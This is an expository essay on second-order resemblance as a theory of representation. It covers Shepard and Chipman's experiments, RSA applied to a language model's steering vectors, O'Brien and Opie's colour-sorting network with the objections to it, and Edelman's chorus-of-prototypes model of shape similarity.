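# Second-order resemblance and representational similarity analysis as evidence of what networks represent

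## First-order and second-order resemblance

Theories of representation try to explain how one thing, such as a word, a map, a pattern of firing in a brain or a list of numbers inside an artificial neural network, can stand for another. One of the oldest answers is resemblance. On that view, a portrait stands for its sitter because it looks like the sitter, and the idea of a tomato has a little of the tomato's redness and roundness. Few people now expect to find anything red and round in the brain of someone looking at a tomato, but the theory survives in a more abstract form, on which the relations among internal states mirror the relations among things in the world. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman tested this form experimentally in 1970, under the name second-order isomorphism. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning now routinely measure this mirroring using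 methods such as representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of distances, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how alike two systems' similarity tables are from 0 to 1.

### Vehicle, target and content

In a car's fuel gauge, the needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. The fuel in the tank is the *target*, the thing, property or domain that the vehicle represents. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about the target, for example that the tank is half full. If the needle sticks at the halfway mark while the tank runs dry, the vehicle stays the same but the target changes, so the content becomes false.

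O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?*, which defends resemblance theories in the philosophy of mind, defines *first-order resemblance* as the sharing of one or more properties. Paintings, sculptures and scale models depend on it. But a fuel gauge's needle shares no property with a tank of petrol that would help a driver, and brain tissue likewise shares no useful property with most of what people think about. *Second-order resemblance* requires only that the relations among a set of vehicles mirror the relations among their targets. The needle's positions, ordered from left to right, correspond to levels of fuel, ordered from less to more. A column of lights or a varying voltage could preserve the same order, so second-order resemblance doesn't require the vehicles to be made of any particular material.

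The definition can be exact. Let V be a set of vehicles and R the relations among them, and let O be a set of targets and S the relations among those. The relations can be spatial, causal, inferential or of any other kind. The two systems resemble each other at second order if there is a mapping *f* that pairs at least some members of V one-to-one with members of O, and a mapping *g* that pairs at least some relations in R one-to-one with relations in S, such that:

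whenever *r* holds between v₁ and v₂, the relation *g(r)* holds between *f*(v₁) and *f*(v₂).

For the gauge, *f* maps each needle position to a fuel level, and *g* maps the relation "at least as far right as" to "at least as much as".

The words "at least some" make this a weak condition, and there are stronger ones. A gauge that works from a quarter full upwards but moves at random below that has a *partial match* with the fuel, since the mapping preserves order over only part of its range. A *homomorphism* covers every vehicle and preserves every relation among them, although several vehicles may share one target. A worn gauge whose needle can settle at either of two neighbouring positions when the tank is half full would still qualify. An *isomorphism* pairs every vehicle with exactly one target and every target with exactly one vehicle, and a relation holds on one side exactly when its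 counterpart holds on the other. Two isomorphic systems therefore cannot be told apart by their pattern of relations alone.

Representing systems are seldom isomorphic to what they represent, although philosophers often write as if isomorphism were the case that matters. Maps leave out streets, for example, and gauges have slack. In psychology and machine-learning papers, "second-order isomorphism" usually means an approximate match, measured by a correlation.

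### Activation space and the dissimilarity matrix

Applying the definition to a neural network requires some relation among the network's internal states, and distance is the usual choice. *Activation space* has one axis for each unit, so that each pattern of activation is a single point. Imagine a layer with only two units and three pictures to show it. The cat produces the activations (1, 1), the dog (1, 4) and the lorry (5, 1). Ordinary straight-line distance then gives this table:

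| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Lorry | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A *dissimilarity matrix* is a table of how far apart a system's responses are for every pair of items. The diagonal is always zero and the two halves mirror each other, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 informative numbers, or three for three items.

Another network might respond to the same pictures with (6, 2), (3, 2) and (6, 6). None of the three pictures produces the same activations in both networks, but the distances are again 3, 4 and 5, so the points have the same arrangement and the two dissimilarity matrices are identical. The networks share a four-place relation: *a* and *b* are closer to each other than *c* and *d* are.

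A dissimilarity matrix can also come from behaviour alone, without access to internal states. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* estimated the distances among eleven shapes from the responses of 330 online participants, dividing the average success rate by the average response time. Two shapes counted as far apart if people told them apart quickly and accurately.

### Shepard and Chipman's study of the states

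Shepard and Chipman also worked with judgments. They asked people to rank all 105 pairs of fifteen American states by how similar the two states were in shape. The subjects made one ranking while looking at outlines of the states and another from the names alone, relying on memory for the shapes.

Shepard and Chipman compared the two rankings using multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of dissimilarities and places the items as points in a space of few dimensions, with more dissimilar items further apart. Shepard developed a nonmetric version in 1962, and Joseph Kruskal refined it in 1964. This version needs only the rank order of the dissimilarities because, as *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* explains, that order already constrains the positions of the points when the space has fewer dimensions than there are points.

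The states' outlines and names gave much the same results. Petrusic, Baranski and Kennedy (1998), in *Similarity comparisons with remembered and perceived magnitudes*, call the two-dimensional layouts of the states for memory and for perception "quite similar". Shepard and Chipman concluded that psychologists should look for isomorphism between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, not between an individual object and its representation. In their example, the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

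*Renewing the respect for similarity* gives a further reason to give up on inner copies. It argues that a representation that individually resembles its object only postpones the problem of making sense of things, since something would still have to recognise the inner tomato as a tomato.

Both rankings in the experiment came from people's reports of which shapes look alike. The agreement between the rankings is good evidence that memory keeps the similarity relations present in perception. It is evidence about the internal states only if people's judgments follow distances among those states, and the study had no independent measurement of the states to check this.

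Petrusic and colleagues raise a more technical doubt. A spatial layout of the states makes sense only if the underlying judgments are transitive: someone who judges pair A more alike than pair B, and pair B more alike than pair C, must also judge pair A more alike than pair C. Shepard and Chipman asked for a complete ranking, which is transitive by construction, so inconsistent judgments could not show up. A proper test would have required comparing every pair with every other pair, a total of 5,460 comparisons, and Petrusic and colleagues do not blame Shepard and Chipman for skipping it.

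Petrusic and colleagues ran the test on simpler material in their own experiment. Subjects learned a label for each of several horizontal lines of different lengths, then decided which of two pairs of lines was more similar, sometimes from the lines themselves and sometimes from the labels alone. The judgments were transitive and satisfied a condition called intradimensional subtractivity. For four lines in order of length, if the first and third are judged more similar than the second and fourth, then the first and second should be judged more similar than the third and fourth, because both of the larger intervals include the stretch from the second line to the third. The researchers concluded that remembered lengths, like perceived ones, form a scale on which differences are meaningful.

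Subjective length grew as a power of physical length in both perception and memory, but the exponent was 0.546 in perception and 0.697 in memory. Doubling a line therefore makes it look about 1.46 times as long and makes the remembered line about 1.62 times as long. Memory preserved the order of the lines but changed their spacing, and describing such a case requires a graded notion of match.

In Shepard's later work on mental rotation, reaction times indicate that when people picture an object turning, their internal state passes through stages that correspond to the object's intermediate orientations. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton noted that this correspondence does not demonstrate that the internal representations are spatially isomorphic to the objects, and added that Shepard recognised this. The stages could correspond to orientations even if nothing in the head had a spatial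 layout like the object's.

### The same test inside a language model

With an artificial network, researchers can skip the judgments and measure the network's activations directly. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, arranges its representations of words for water the way it arranges its representations of temperatures. Icy water corresponds to 1 °C and boiling water to 100 °C, but the two families of expressions lie far apart in activation space.

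For each concept, Cowley and colleagues took the model's average activation on texts that express the concept and subtracted its average on texts that do not. The result is called a steering vector because adding it to the model's activations while the model writes pushes the text towards the concept. They made sure that the texts about water mentioned no numerical temperatures and that the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words. They then computed what they call moves, the differences between two concepts in the same family, such as the step from icy water to boiling water, or from 1 °C to 100 °C. Within each family they measured the angle between every pair of moves, which produced one dissimilarity matrix for water and one for temperature. Neither matrix included angles between a water vector and a temperature vector. Finally, they computed a rank correlation between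 the two matrices, over 49 moves from 18 water words.

The correlation at the model's tenth layer was 0.62. Some correlation is expected whatever the concepts are, because any two moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the correlation still averaged 0.31, and it exceeded 0.41 in only one shuffle in twenty. So perhaps half of the raw score comes from the way the test builds its tables. The rest is hard to attribute to chance (p ≤ 0.0002).

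Cowley and colleagues found almost no sign that the match came from a simpler, first-order correspondence between the two sets of vectors, in which one direction in activation space would mean "warmer" for both water and numbers. The cosine between a water move and its numerical counterpart averaged 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into component features, and found that "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their twenty most active features. So the two families share an arrangement but hardly any directions, much like the two imaginary networks with the cat, the dog and the lorry.

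### Match, information and content

The word "representation" covers three questions that have different answers: whether two structures match, whether a state carries information about something, and whether the state has content. Saying that the model represents how hot boiling water is therefore leaves unclear which question the result answers.

Two structures can match even when neither carries information about the other. Fifteen pupils lined up by age match fifteen needle positions on a fuel gauge, in order, but nobody can learn a pupil's age from the gauge. A state can also carry information without any interesting match. Suppose a network with three units responds to a picture of a cat with (1, 0, 0), a dog with (0, 1, 0) and a lorry with (0, 0, 1). Anyone with the list of codes can identify the picture from the activations without error. Yet every pair of points is the same distance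 apart, about 1.41, so the dissimilarity matrix doesn't show that a cat is more like a dog than like a lorry. Content differs from both matching and information because it can be false. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle no longer carries any information about the fuel, but it can still give the driver a false reading.

O'Brien separates these relations with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and the furnace lights. The strip indicates the room's temperature because the temperature causes changes in it. The strip's curvature also varies in an orderly way with the temperature, which is a second-order resemblance. O'Brien concludes that this resemblance explains why the furnace lights at the right moment, and that the causal link matters because it maintains the resemblance. A strip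 that warmed and cooled without bending would still be causally sensitive to the room but would never close the circuit, while a strip whose curvature matched the temperature only by coincidence would close it at the right moment.

O'Brien does not think the correspondence between the strip's curvatures and air temperatures is enough to give the strip its content, because the curvatures also match anything else with the same ordering. On his account, the strip represents air temperature because of its effect on behaviour, in this case controlling a furnace that heats the air. The correspondence then determines which temperature each curvature stands for. Content therefore depends on both behavioural effects and correspondence, and measuring similarity structure can provide evidence only for the correspondence.

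A correlation of 0.62 between two dissimilarity matrices measures how well they match, and a high RSA or CKA score between a network and a brain appears to do the same. The central question is whether such a score can ever show that a network's states have a certain content, or only that two sets of states share an arrangement.

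## Resemblance as the ground of content in neural networks

O'Brien's view of the thermostat, on which content needs both a correspondence and an effect on behaviour, is part of a larger theory he developed with Jon Opie. They built much of it with neural networks in mind. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple linked units, have to accept a resemblance theory of content if thinking comes from a network's own dynamics and not from explicit rules.

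### Why causal links are not enough

A driver who believes that the tank is nearly empty stops for petrol because of what she believes, so content seems to make a difference to behaviour. But her brain moves her arms and legs through its *intrinsic properties*, the ones it has whatever its surroundings. Most philosophers add that content depends partly on things outside the head, such as which tank the driver has had dealings with. O'Brien argues that these three claims conflict, because if only intrinsic properties move the muscles, and they don't fix content, then content seems to have no part in moving them. He calls this the *content causation problem*.

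O'Brien blames the habit of treating representation as a relation between just two things, a vehicle and a target. Following the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he adds an *interpretation*, the effect that the vehicle has on whoever uses it. A map brings a hiker to think about a valley. An internal state can't work by prompting another thought, because that thought would need an interpretation too. O'Brien therefore takes the interpretation of an internal state to be a change in how the system is disposed to behave towards the target. The driver's belief is about the tank partly because it makes her ready to do something about the tank. A theory of content then has to explain how a relation between vehicle and target could give a system this readiness.

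Causation has been the most popular candidate for that relation. In Dretske's version, an internal state represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and if evolution, learning or a designer has, for that reason, recruited the state to control behaviour. O'Brien aims his thermostat argument at this theory. A strip that warmed without bending would never light the furnace, and he concludes more generally that however the world alters an internal state, what the state does next depends on its own properties and on the machinery around it.

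His other example is of some bacteria that live without oxygen and contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes these bacteria down into deeper water, where there is little oxygen. O'Brien, who takes the point from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, concludes that evolution kept the magnets because their direction corresponds to the direction of safe water, although the two aren't causally linked.

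Dretske has an answer to the bacteria example, since he says that indication usually rests on causation but can rest on any covariation that isn't a coincidence. O'Brien replies that this turns Dretske's view into something close to a resemblance theory. The thermostat example is also less damaging to Dretske than O'Brien suggests. Dretske requires not only that the temperature cause the state but also that someone or something recruit the state to control behaviour, and nobody would recruit a strip that doesn't bend. O'Brien grants that the causal link maintains the match between the strip and the temperature, so the example shows that causal links are not sufficient for content, but not that a theory of content can leave them out.

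O'Brien also rejects convention as the ground of content. Words stand for things by convention, but using a convention requires applying a rule, which already takes representation. That leaves him with resemblance, which has to be second-order in a brain because brain tissue shares so few properties with what it represents.

### Structural and functional resemblance

Second-order resemblance does not specify what sort of relations hold among the vehicles. O'Brien and Opie distinguish two sorts, in work that includes *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004). In one, *structural resemblance*, physical relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the targets. A thermometer's mercury column is physically longer at 30 °C than at 20 °C, no matter who reads it. The bends of the thermostat's strip are another example. The psychologist Stephen Palmer called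 this a *natural isomorphism*, because the constraints that sustain the match are inherent in the vehicles rather than imposed from outside.

In *functional resemblance*, the causal relations among vehicles match the relations among the things they represent. O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Functional resemblance and the internalization of rules*, use the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape, built to add whole numbers. Whenever the marks *a* and *b* lead the machine to write *c*, the corresponding numbers satisfy *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) = *f*(*c*), where *f* maps each mark to its number. The causal relations among the marks therefore mirror addition, although the shapes of marks such as "2", "3" and "5" do not mirror the relations among the numbers.

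O'Brien and Opie use the idea to separate systems that represent a rule from systems that merely obey it. The planets obey Newton's law of gravitation without representing it. A computer that simulates the planets does represent them, because its builders arranged the causal relations among its states to mirror the relations among the planets. O'Brien and Opie extend this to human vision. Shepard had pointed out that people who have an illusion of movement tend to see the object travel along a geometrically simple path. O'Brien and Opie infer that the brain represents the geometry of motion and does not just conform to it. This is a weaker case than the Turing machine. They admit that nobody knew which brain processes produce the illusion, so they had to assume that the causal relations among those processes mirror the paths people see.

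Anyone who wants content to explain behaviour has a reason to prefer structural to functional resemblance, because it copes better with the content causation problem. A functional resemblance consists in what the vehicles cause, so it can't also explain why they cause it. A structural resemblance depends on properties such as the length of a mercury column or the bend of a bimetallic strip, which are there before anything uses them and can therefore help explain what happens when something does. Analog devices rely on the same kind of resemblance. O'Brien and Opie describe analog computers as machines driven by internal models that resemble what they represent, and Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are simply analog representations, like those in thermometers and clocks with hands.

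The boundary between the two is not always sharp. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses the psychologist Kenneth Craik's example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but it works in the same way as one in certain respects. Morgan concludes that researchers should judge whether a mechanism is a model by how it works, not by its static properties. The positions of Kelvin's pulleys are physical, but they match the tide only while the machine is running.

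The same issue arises for a neural network's hidden layer, the units between input and output. O'Brien and Opie count the distances between activation patterns as physical relations, because the patterns are physical states. But a hidden layer produces only one pattern at a time. The distances on a paper map are all present at once, whereas a network's response to a cat is over by the time it responds to a lorry. Morgan considers a reply of this kind on behalf of the philosopher William Ramsey, that the relations are only latent in the network, but rejects it on the same grounds as before, that what counts is how the mechanism works.

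### A network that sorts colours

O'Brien and Opie's main worked example is a small network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell designed for a study of whether different networks can share content. O'Brien and Opie rebuilt it and examined its weights in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005). The network receives a *reflectance spectrum*, a record of how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, and has to name the colour that a normal human observer would see. The data are 523 spectra that researchers at the University of Kuopio in Finland measured from the colour cards of the *Munsell Book of Color*. Each spectrum has 61 numbers, one for every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700, so the network has 61 input units. These connect to three hidden units, which connect to five output units that encode red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

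After training, Laakso and Cottrell's network put more than 90% of the spectra in the right category. O'Brien and Opie reproduced the result and examined the hidden layer. It has three units, so its activation space can be plotted in three dimensions. The points for each colour lay in a separate region, and planes could divide the regions. O'Brien and Opie also hold that distances between the points corresponded to similarities among the spectra, which makes the hidden patterns a case of structural resemblance.

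They were not satisfied with this because they think a process is a computation only if the contents of its representations shape its course. The hidden patterns are the outcome of the process that turns a spectrum into a hidden pattern, so they don't shape it. The weights on the connections between the input and hidden layers do, so if content is to guide the processing, the weights must have content. Ramsey had denied that there was any point in attributing content to the weights. In a conventional computer program, one stored rule governs one step, but a trained network spreads everything it has learned over all its weights, and no single weight encodes any particular instruction.

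O'Brien and Opie first tested whether training always produces much the same weights. They trained 20 networks to near-perfect accuracy on the colour task, each from different starting weights, and correlated the weights of every pair of networks. The 190 correlations were spread around an average of zero. Because networks that did the same task had unrelated weights, O'Brien and Opie inferred that there was probably no simple relation between a network's weights and the colours either.

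Hidden units have no fixed order, which complicates comparing networks by their weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the network's table of weights but not what it computes. Three units can come in six orders, so two networks that had learned identical sets of weights would line up only one time in six. O'Brien and Opie do not mention reordering the units before comparing the networks. Order alone can't account for their result, though. If all 20 networks had learned the same three sets of weights, about 32 of the 190 pairs would have matched closely, but the correlations followed a bell curve.

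They then looked for a different kind of match, between a network's weights and the average spectrum of each colour. The 61 weights that feed one hidden unit form what they call a *fan-in*, which, like a spectrum, has one number for each wavelength. They trained another series of networks on a simpler task, with about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and plotted the three fan-ins beside the average spectra. In the network they present as typical, the weights into the second hidden unit rose and fell with wavelength much as the average red spectrum does. The weights into the third unit followed the green spectrum, and those into the first followed the blue.

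The match is second-order, since a weight shares no property with a reflectance and only the pattern of larger and smaller values is the same. It is also structural, because connection strengths are physical properties of the network. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the fan-ins represent the colours and that this resemblance drives the processing. Their evidence is two similar-looking plots. They give no correlation for the match and do not say how many networks in the series showed it as clearly.

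### Why the weights match the spectra

The argument that the resemblance drives the processing rests on a piece of arithmetic. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, an operation called the *dot product*:

**w** · **x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₁*x*₆₁ = |**w**| |**x**| cos *θ*

Here **w** is the fan-in, **x** is the spectrum, |**w**| and |**x**| are their vector lengths, and *θ* is the angle between them. The cosine is largest when *θ* is zero, which happens when the spectrum has the same profile as the weights. O'Brien and Opie therefore describe each fan-in as a filter for inputs of a particular shape. Each unit's activity depends on how closely the spectrum resembles its weights, and the three units together place each spectrum on a three-dimensional map of these resemblances.

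A smaller version with three wavelength bands (short, middle and long) shows the extent of this. Suppose a typical red surface reflects (1, 2, 6), a green one (2, 6, 2), a blue one (6, 3, 1) and a pale grey one (5, 5, 5). The table gives the dot product of each surface with three possible sets of weights.

| Surface | Weights (1, 2, 6) | Weights (−2, −1, 3) | Weights (0, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
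| Red | 41 | 14 | 4 |
| Green | 26 | −4 | −4 |
| Blue | 18 | −12 | −2 |
| Pale grey | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The weights (1, 2, 6) are an exact copy of the red spectrum. They give red a higher score than green or blue, as O'Brien and Opie would expect, but they give pale grey the highest score. The dot product depends on the length of the input as well as its angle to the weights, so a bright surface can score higher than one whose spectrum matches the weights. Subtracting 3 from every weight gives (−2, −1, 3), which rises and falls in the same way, but now grey scores zero and red scores highest. Two fan-ins can thus resemble the red spectrum equally well, in the sense of rising and falling with it, and still give a grey surface quite different scores.

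The weights (0, −1, 1) also single out red, although the red spectrum rises steadily from short to long wavelengths and these weights dip in the middle. To detect red, a unit needs weights that score red surfaces above whatever it has to distinguish them from. Copying the red spectrum is one way to get such weights, but not always the best. Later connections can compensate for a poor filter by comparing the three units, which is another reason why no individual fan-in has to resemble a colour.

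Someone might also suspect that the match is a by-product of training. O'Brien and Opie trained their first networks by *backpropagation*, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and the same method would be the natural choice for the simpler task. For one training example, the adjustment to the weight from input *i* to a given hidden unit is

change in *wᵢ* = *c* × *xᵢ*

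where *c* depends on the error and on the hidden unit but is the same for all 61 of its weights. Each step therefore adds a multiple of the spectrum itself to the fan-in, or subtracts one. At the end of training, the fan-in is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of the spectra that the network has seen. If a unit comes to favour red, the red spectra enter that sum mostly with plus signs and the others mostly with minus signs, and the result will tend to look like red.

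Some likeness between weights and data is therefore built into the method, but the match with particular colours depends on the labels. If the network had learned to sort the same spectra into arbitrary groups, its weights would still be sums of spectra, but nothing would push one of them towards the average red. It doesn't matter for the theory that training produced the match, just as a map can guide travellers when a surveyor made it by copying features of the land. But backpropagation would produce this likeness in a small network whether or not the weights are representations, so finding it there does little to support O'Brien and Opie's conclusion. Testing whether the network relies on the likeness would mean altering it, for instance by changing the weights so that they fit the average spectra less well and checking whether the network sorts colours worse. O'Brien and Opie report no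 such test, and the weights (0, −1, 1) suggest that it would not always support them.

They say they expect their proposal to apply to connectionist systems generally, but the original task in their own paper is a hard case for it. That network named five colours well with only three hidden units, so it couldn't have had a unit for each colour's average spectrum and must have recognised some colours by combinations of units. The simplified task, with three colours and three units, is the most likely to produce a tidy pairing of units with colours.

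Other tasks lack a useful average for the weights to match. The colour cards within a category have broadly similar spectra, but the average of a thousand photographs of cats, in every position and light, is a blur, and weights that copied it would detect few cats. In a network with many layers, the weights beyond the first layer receive the activations of other units, not spectra or pixels. A fan-in there could resemble a typical pattern of activity in the layer below without resembling anything outside the network. Larger networks could still have a more complicated structural resemblance, but O'Brien and Opie's three fan-ins give little indication of what it would be. O'Brien accepts a similar limit on the thermostat example, and says it is still an open question whether resemblance can explain behaviour in more sophisticated creatures.

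### Koch's objection and O'Brien's reply

Koch's *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, a commentary published alongside O'Brien's paper in 2015, questions whether the theory needs resemblance. O'Brien introduced interpretation to solve the content causation problem. On his account, for a state to be about the tank is ultimately for it to dispose the driver to act towards the tank in certain ways. Koch proposes to treat such a disposition as the property of having some other property that will produce the behaviour when the right stimulus arrives. A brain can have that sort of property on its own. So the dispositions in the three-part account already explain how content can cause behaviour, and resemblance is "only indirectly relevant" to the problem.

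Koch adds that resemblance might even make the problem disappear. The relations among a set of vehicles depend on the intrinsic properties of those vehicles taken together, just as the distances on a map depend on where the marks are. If these relations fix the contents, then the brain's intrinsic properties fix its contents collectively, even if they don't fix them one at a time. Content would then not lie beyond those properties, so there would be no conflict to resolve. We would still need to explain how a representation comes to apply to one target and not another.

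O'Brien, in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, sees a danger in explaining content by dispositions alone. If a state's content is fixed entirely by its effects on behaviour, then content is a product of cognition and can't be among the causes of behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts this and denies that content causes anything, but O'Brien wants to keep its causal role. He argues that the dispositions themselves need explaining. The *Mona Lisa* makes people think of a dark-haired woman with an enigmatic smile, partly because the painting resembles such a woman. An account that mentioned only the thoughts, and not the likeness that prompts them, would be incomplete. Similarly, something about an internal state must explain why it disposes its owner towards one part of the world, and having set aside convention and causation, he thinks only resemblance can do so.

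O'Brien is right that dispositions need explaining, but the *Mona Lisa* is an awkward model for a brain or a network. The painting affects people who can recognise the likeness, consciously or unconsciously, as O'Brien himself says. Nothing inside a thermostat or a colour network recognises that one thing is like another. The thermostat's strip bends and the circuit closes, and an engineer could explain both events from the shape of the strip and the position of the contact, without mentioning the temperature that the shape corresponds to.

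The correspondence between the strip's bend and the room's temperature explains why the furnace lights when the room is cold. Given the wiring, a strip with the same bend in a warm room would also light the furnace, but at the wrong time. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski emphasise this role in *Structural representations* (2017), where they call structural similarity a "fuel of success", a relation that a system can exploit. Similarly, the colour network's weights and an incoming spectrum determine which output unit becomes active, and the fit between weights and colours helps explain why the answer is usually correct. This is less than O'Brien wanted, because resemblance explains why behaviour succeeds but does not produce the behaviour. Content still helps explain the network's success, which a list of its internal events would not.

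A correspondence can't explain a system's success unless the system relies on it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore requires that a system use a correspondence to carry out its task before the correspondence can help determine what the system's states represent.

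## Edelman's theory that perception represents similarities

O'Brien and Opie trained a network to name colours and then searched its weights for a resemblance. The computer scientist Shimon Edelman instead designed a model of vision so that a resemblance would hold. In *Representation is representation of similarities* (1998), he argues that the visual system keeps track of how similar shapes are to one another and does not need to reconstruct each shape.

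Edelman was arguing against the view, which he associates with the vision scientist David Marr, that seeing should produce a geometrical replica of the scene. Attempts to make computers recover such replicas from images had met with little success. People also misjudge the slant, curvature and even the size of what they look at, but they do much better when they compare shapes with one another, as Shepard and Chipman's subjects did. Edelman takes this as a hint about what vision is for.

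### The chorus of prototypes

The theory starts from a *shape space*. Suppose a computer artist can turn any four-legged animal into any other by adjusting a few settings, such as leg length or neck thickness. Each combination of settings is a point in the space, and similar animals lie close together. Edelman calls similarities in this space *distal*, meaning out in the world, and those among an observer's internal states *proximal*. He allows each class of objects its own settings and doesn't expect cows and teapots to fit in one space.

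Four steps lead from the distal space to the proximal one. The settings determine an object's geometry. The geometry, viewpoint and lighting determine an image on the retina. The visual system then takes many measurements of the image and reduces them to a few numbers that depend on shape and hardly at all on viewpoint or lighting.

Edelman's model, the *chorus of prototypes*, carries out the last step with a set of modules. Each module is a small network that learns to recognise one reference object, its prototype, from several views. After training, a cow module responds about equally to a cow from any angle, and its response weakens gradually as the shape becomes less like a cow. In one simulation, the response of a module trained on ten random views of an object changed much more with the object's shape than with the viewpoint.

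Any image therefore activates every module to some degree. The model represents the object as a list of responses, one number per module, which is a point in an activation space whose axes are the prototypes. Edelman compares this to finding a position on a map from several landmarks. The strongest response alone gives the object's nearest category, but the full list also places a particular animal among others of its kind and can describe an animal that has no module of its own.

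### Three prototypes and two new animals

Suppose that animals differ only in leg length and neck length, in units that put a pig at (0, 0), a moose at (6, 0) and a goose at (0, 6). The model has a module for each of these three, and each module responds to an animal with

response = e^(−*d*²/36)

where *d* is the distance in shape space between the animal and the module's prototype. A module gives 1 for its own prototype and 0.37 for anything 6 units away. Now show the model a sheep at (2, 1) and a llama at (4, 5), neither of which it has met before. The sheep's squared distance from the pig is 2² + 1² = 5, so the pig module gives e^(−5/36), or 0.87.

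| Animal | Pig module | Moose module | Goose module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Llama | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The three modules' responses are enough to locate each animal. Their responses to the sheep imply squared distances of 5, 17 and 29 from the three prototypes, and (2, 1) is the only point at those distances. With only the pig and moose modules, the model would respond identically to the sheep and to an animal at (2, −1), whose neck is shorter than a pig's.

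The next table compares distances between animals in shape space with straight-line distances between their lists of responses.

| Pair | Shape space | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep and pig | 2.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama and goose | 4.12 | 0.49 |
| Sheep and moose | 4.12 | 0.70 |
| Sheep and llama | 4.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama and moose | 5.39 | 0.74 |
| Sheep and goose | 5.39 | 0.89 |
| Llama and pig | 6.40 | 0.73 |

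The two columns mostly rise together, but not always. The sheep is a little closer to the moose than to the llama in shape space, but closer to the llama in the responses.

A pilot version with ten modules did something similar with real shapes. It grouped a giraffe, which was new to it, with the four-legged animals it had learned. It ranked a manatee as most similar to a tuna, then a cow, then a car. Edelman blames such confusions on the coarse measurements at the model's input, which blurred the images.

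### When the mapping preserves similarity

A mapping from shapes to internal states can be more or less faithful. The weakest requirement is that different shapes produce different states, but this gives no guidance about a new shape. If each shape's nearest neighbour in shape space is also its nearest neighbour internally, the system can sort new objects into kinds. The most faithful mapping preserves the rank order of all the distances between shapes, so nonmetric scaling can recover their original arrangement, apart from its size and orientation. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar (1997), in *Similarity, Connectionism, and the Problem of Representation in Vision*, argue that a system with matching ranks can classify shapes perfectly because it preserves the clusters that exist in the world.

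A mapping that preserves the rank order of similarities everywhere can only shift, rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale the space, and a set of graded modules does none of these exactly. Edelman therefore requires only that the mapping preserve the order locally, within a class of objects, and says that any smooth and invertible mapping does this.

His appendix is more careful. On a small scale, a smooth mapping can stretch the space more in one direction than in another, so that a tiny sphere becomes an ellipsoid. Let *q* be the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest. If one nearby shape is more than *q* times as far away as another, it will stay further away after the mapping. When the two distances are closer than that, their order can reverse, however small the region. Around the sheep in the example, *q* is about 1.4. Smoothness thus guarantees a rough ordering of similarities,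 and how rough depends on the modules' positions and how sharply their responses fall off.

### Cutzu and Edelman's experiment

Shepard and Chipman could compare people's layouts of the American states only with one another and with the map's appearance. In *Representation of Object Similarity in Human Vision*, Cutzu and Edelman (1997) built a known arrangement into their stimuli and tested whether people's responses would reveal it. A computer drew the stimuli, which were solid, animal-like shapes, from 70 parameters. They chose the parameter values so that the shapes formed a regular two-dimensional pattern in the 70-dimensional parameter space, in one case a cross.

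Across three kinds of task, the subjects judged the similarity of pairs of shapes, decided whether a shape matched one they had seen a moment before, and recalled shapes from long-term memory. The researchers combined response times and error rates into a measure of how similar each pair appeared, and used nonmetric scaling to place the shapes on a plane.

The recovered layouts reproduced the planned patterns. For the cross, the coefficient of congruence between the planned and recovered layouts was 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds, because randomly reordering the points still gave an average of 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The mismatch remaining after the best possible alignment of the two layouts separates the result from chance more clearly. It was 0.66, compared with 3.14 for random orderings.

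In one control, distances between the raw images did not recover the pattern, so the subjects weren't just comparing the pictures point by point. In another, the researchers moved each animal's parts to a common centre, making starlike nonsense objects, and the recovered layouts were consistently worse. Edelman takes this to mean that the ability depends on familiar kinds of object. The result also counts against the idea that people rebuild any shape they see from its geometry, since that should work for nonsense objects too.

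A chorus-like model reproduced the result, with a congruence of 0.98 and a remaining mismatch of 1.11. It measured the similarity of two shapes by the angle between their lists of responses, so reducing every response by the same proportion would make no difference. But the model had some help, because its prototypes were the shapes at the corners of the cross it was supposed to recover. The simulation shows that a chorus with well-placed modules can preserve the arrangement, but not that people have such modules, and Edelman grants that the human data fit other smooth mappings as well. *Representation of Similarity in Three-Dimensional Object Discrimination* (Edelman, 1995) reports four earlier experiments, from which he suggested only that prototypes may span the space.

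### Whether distal similarity exists

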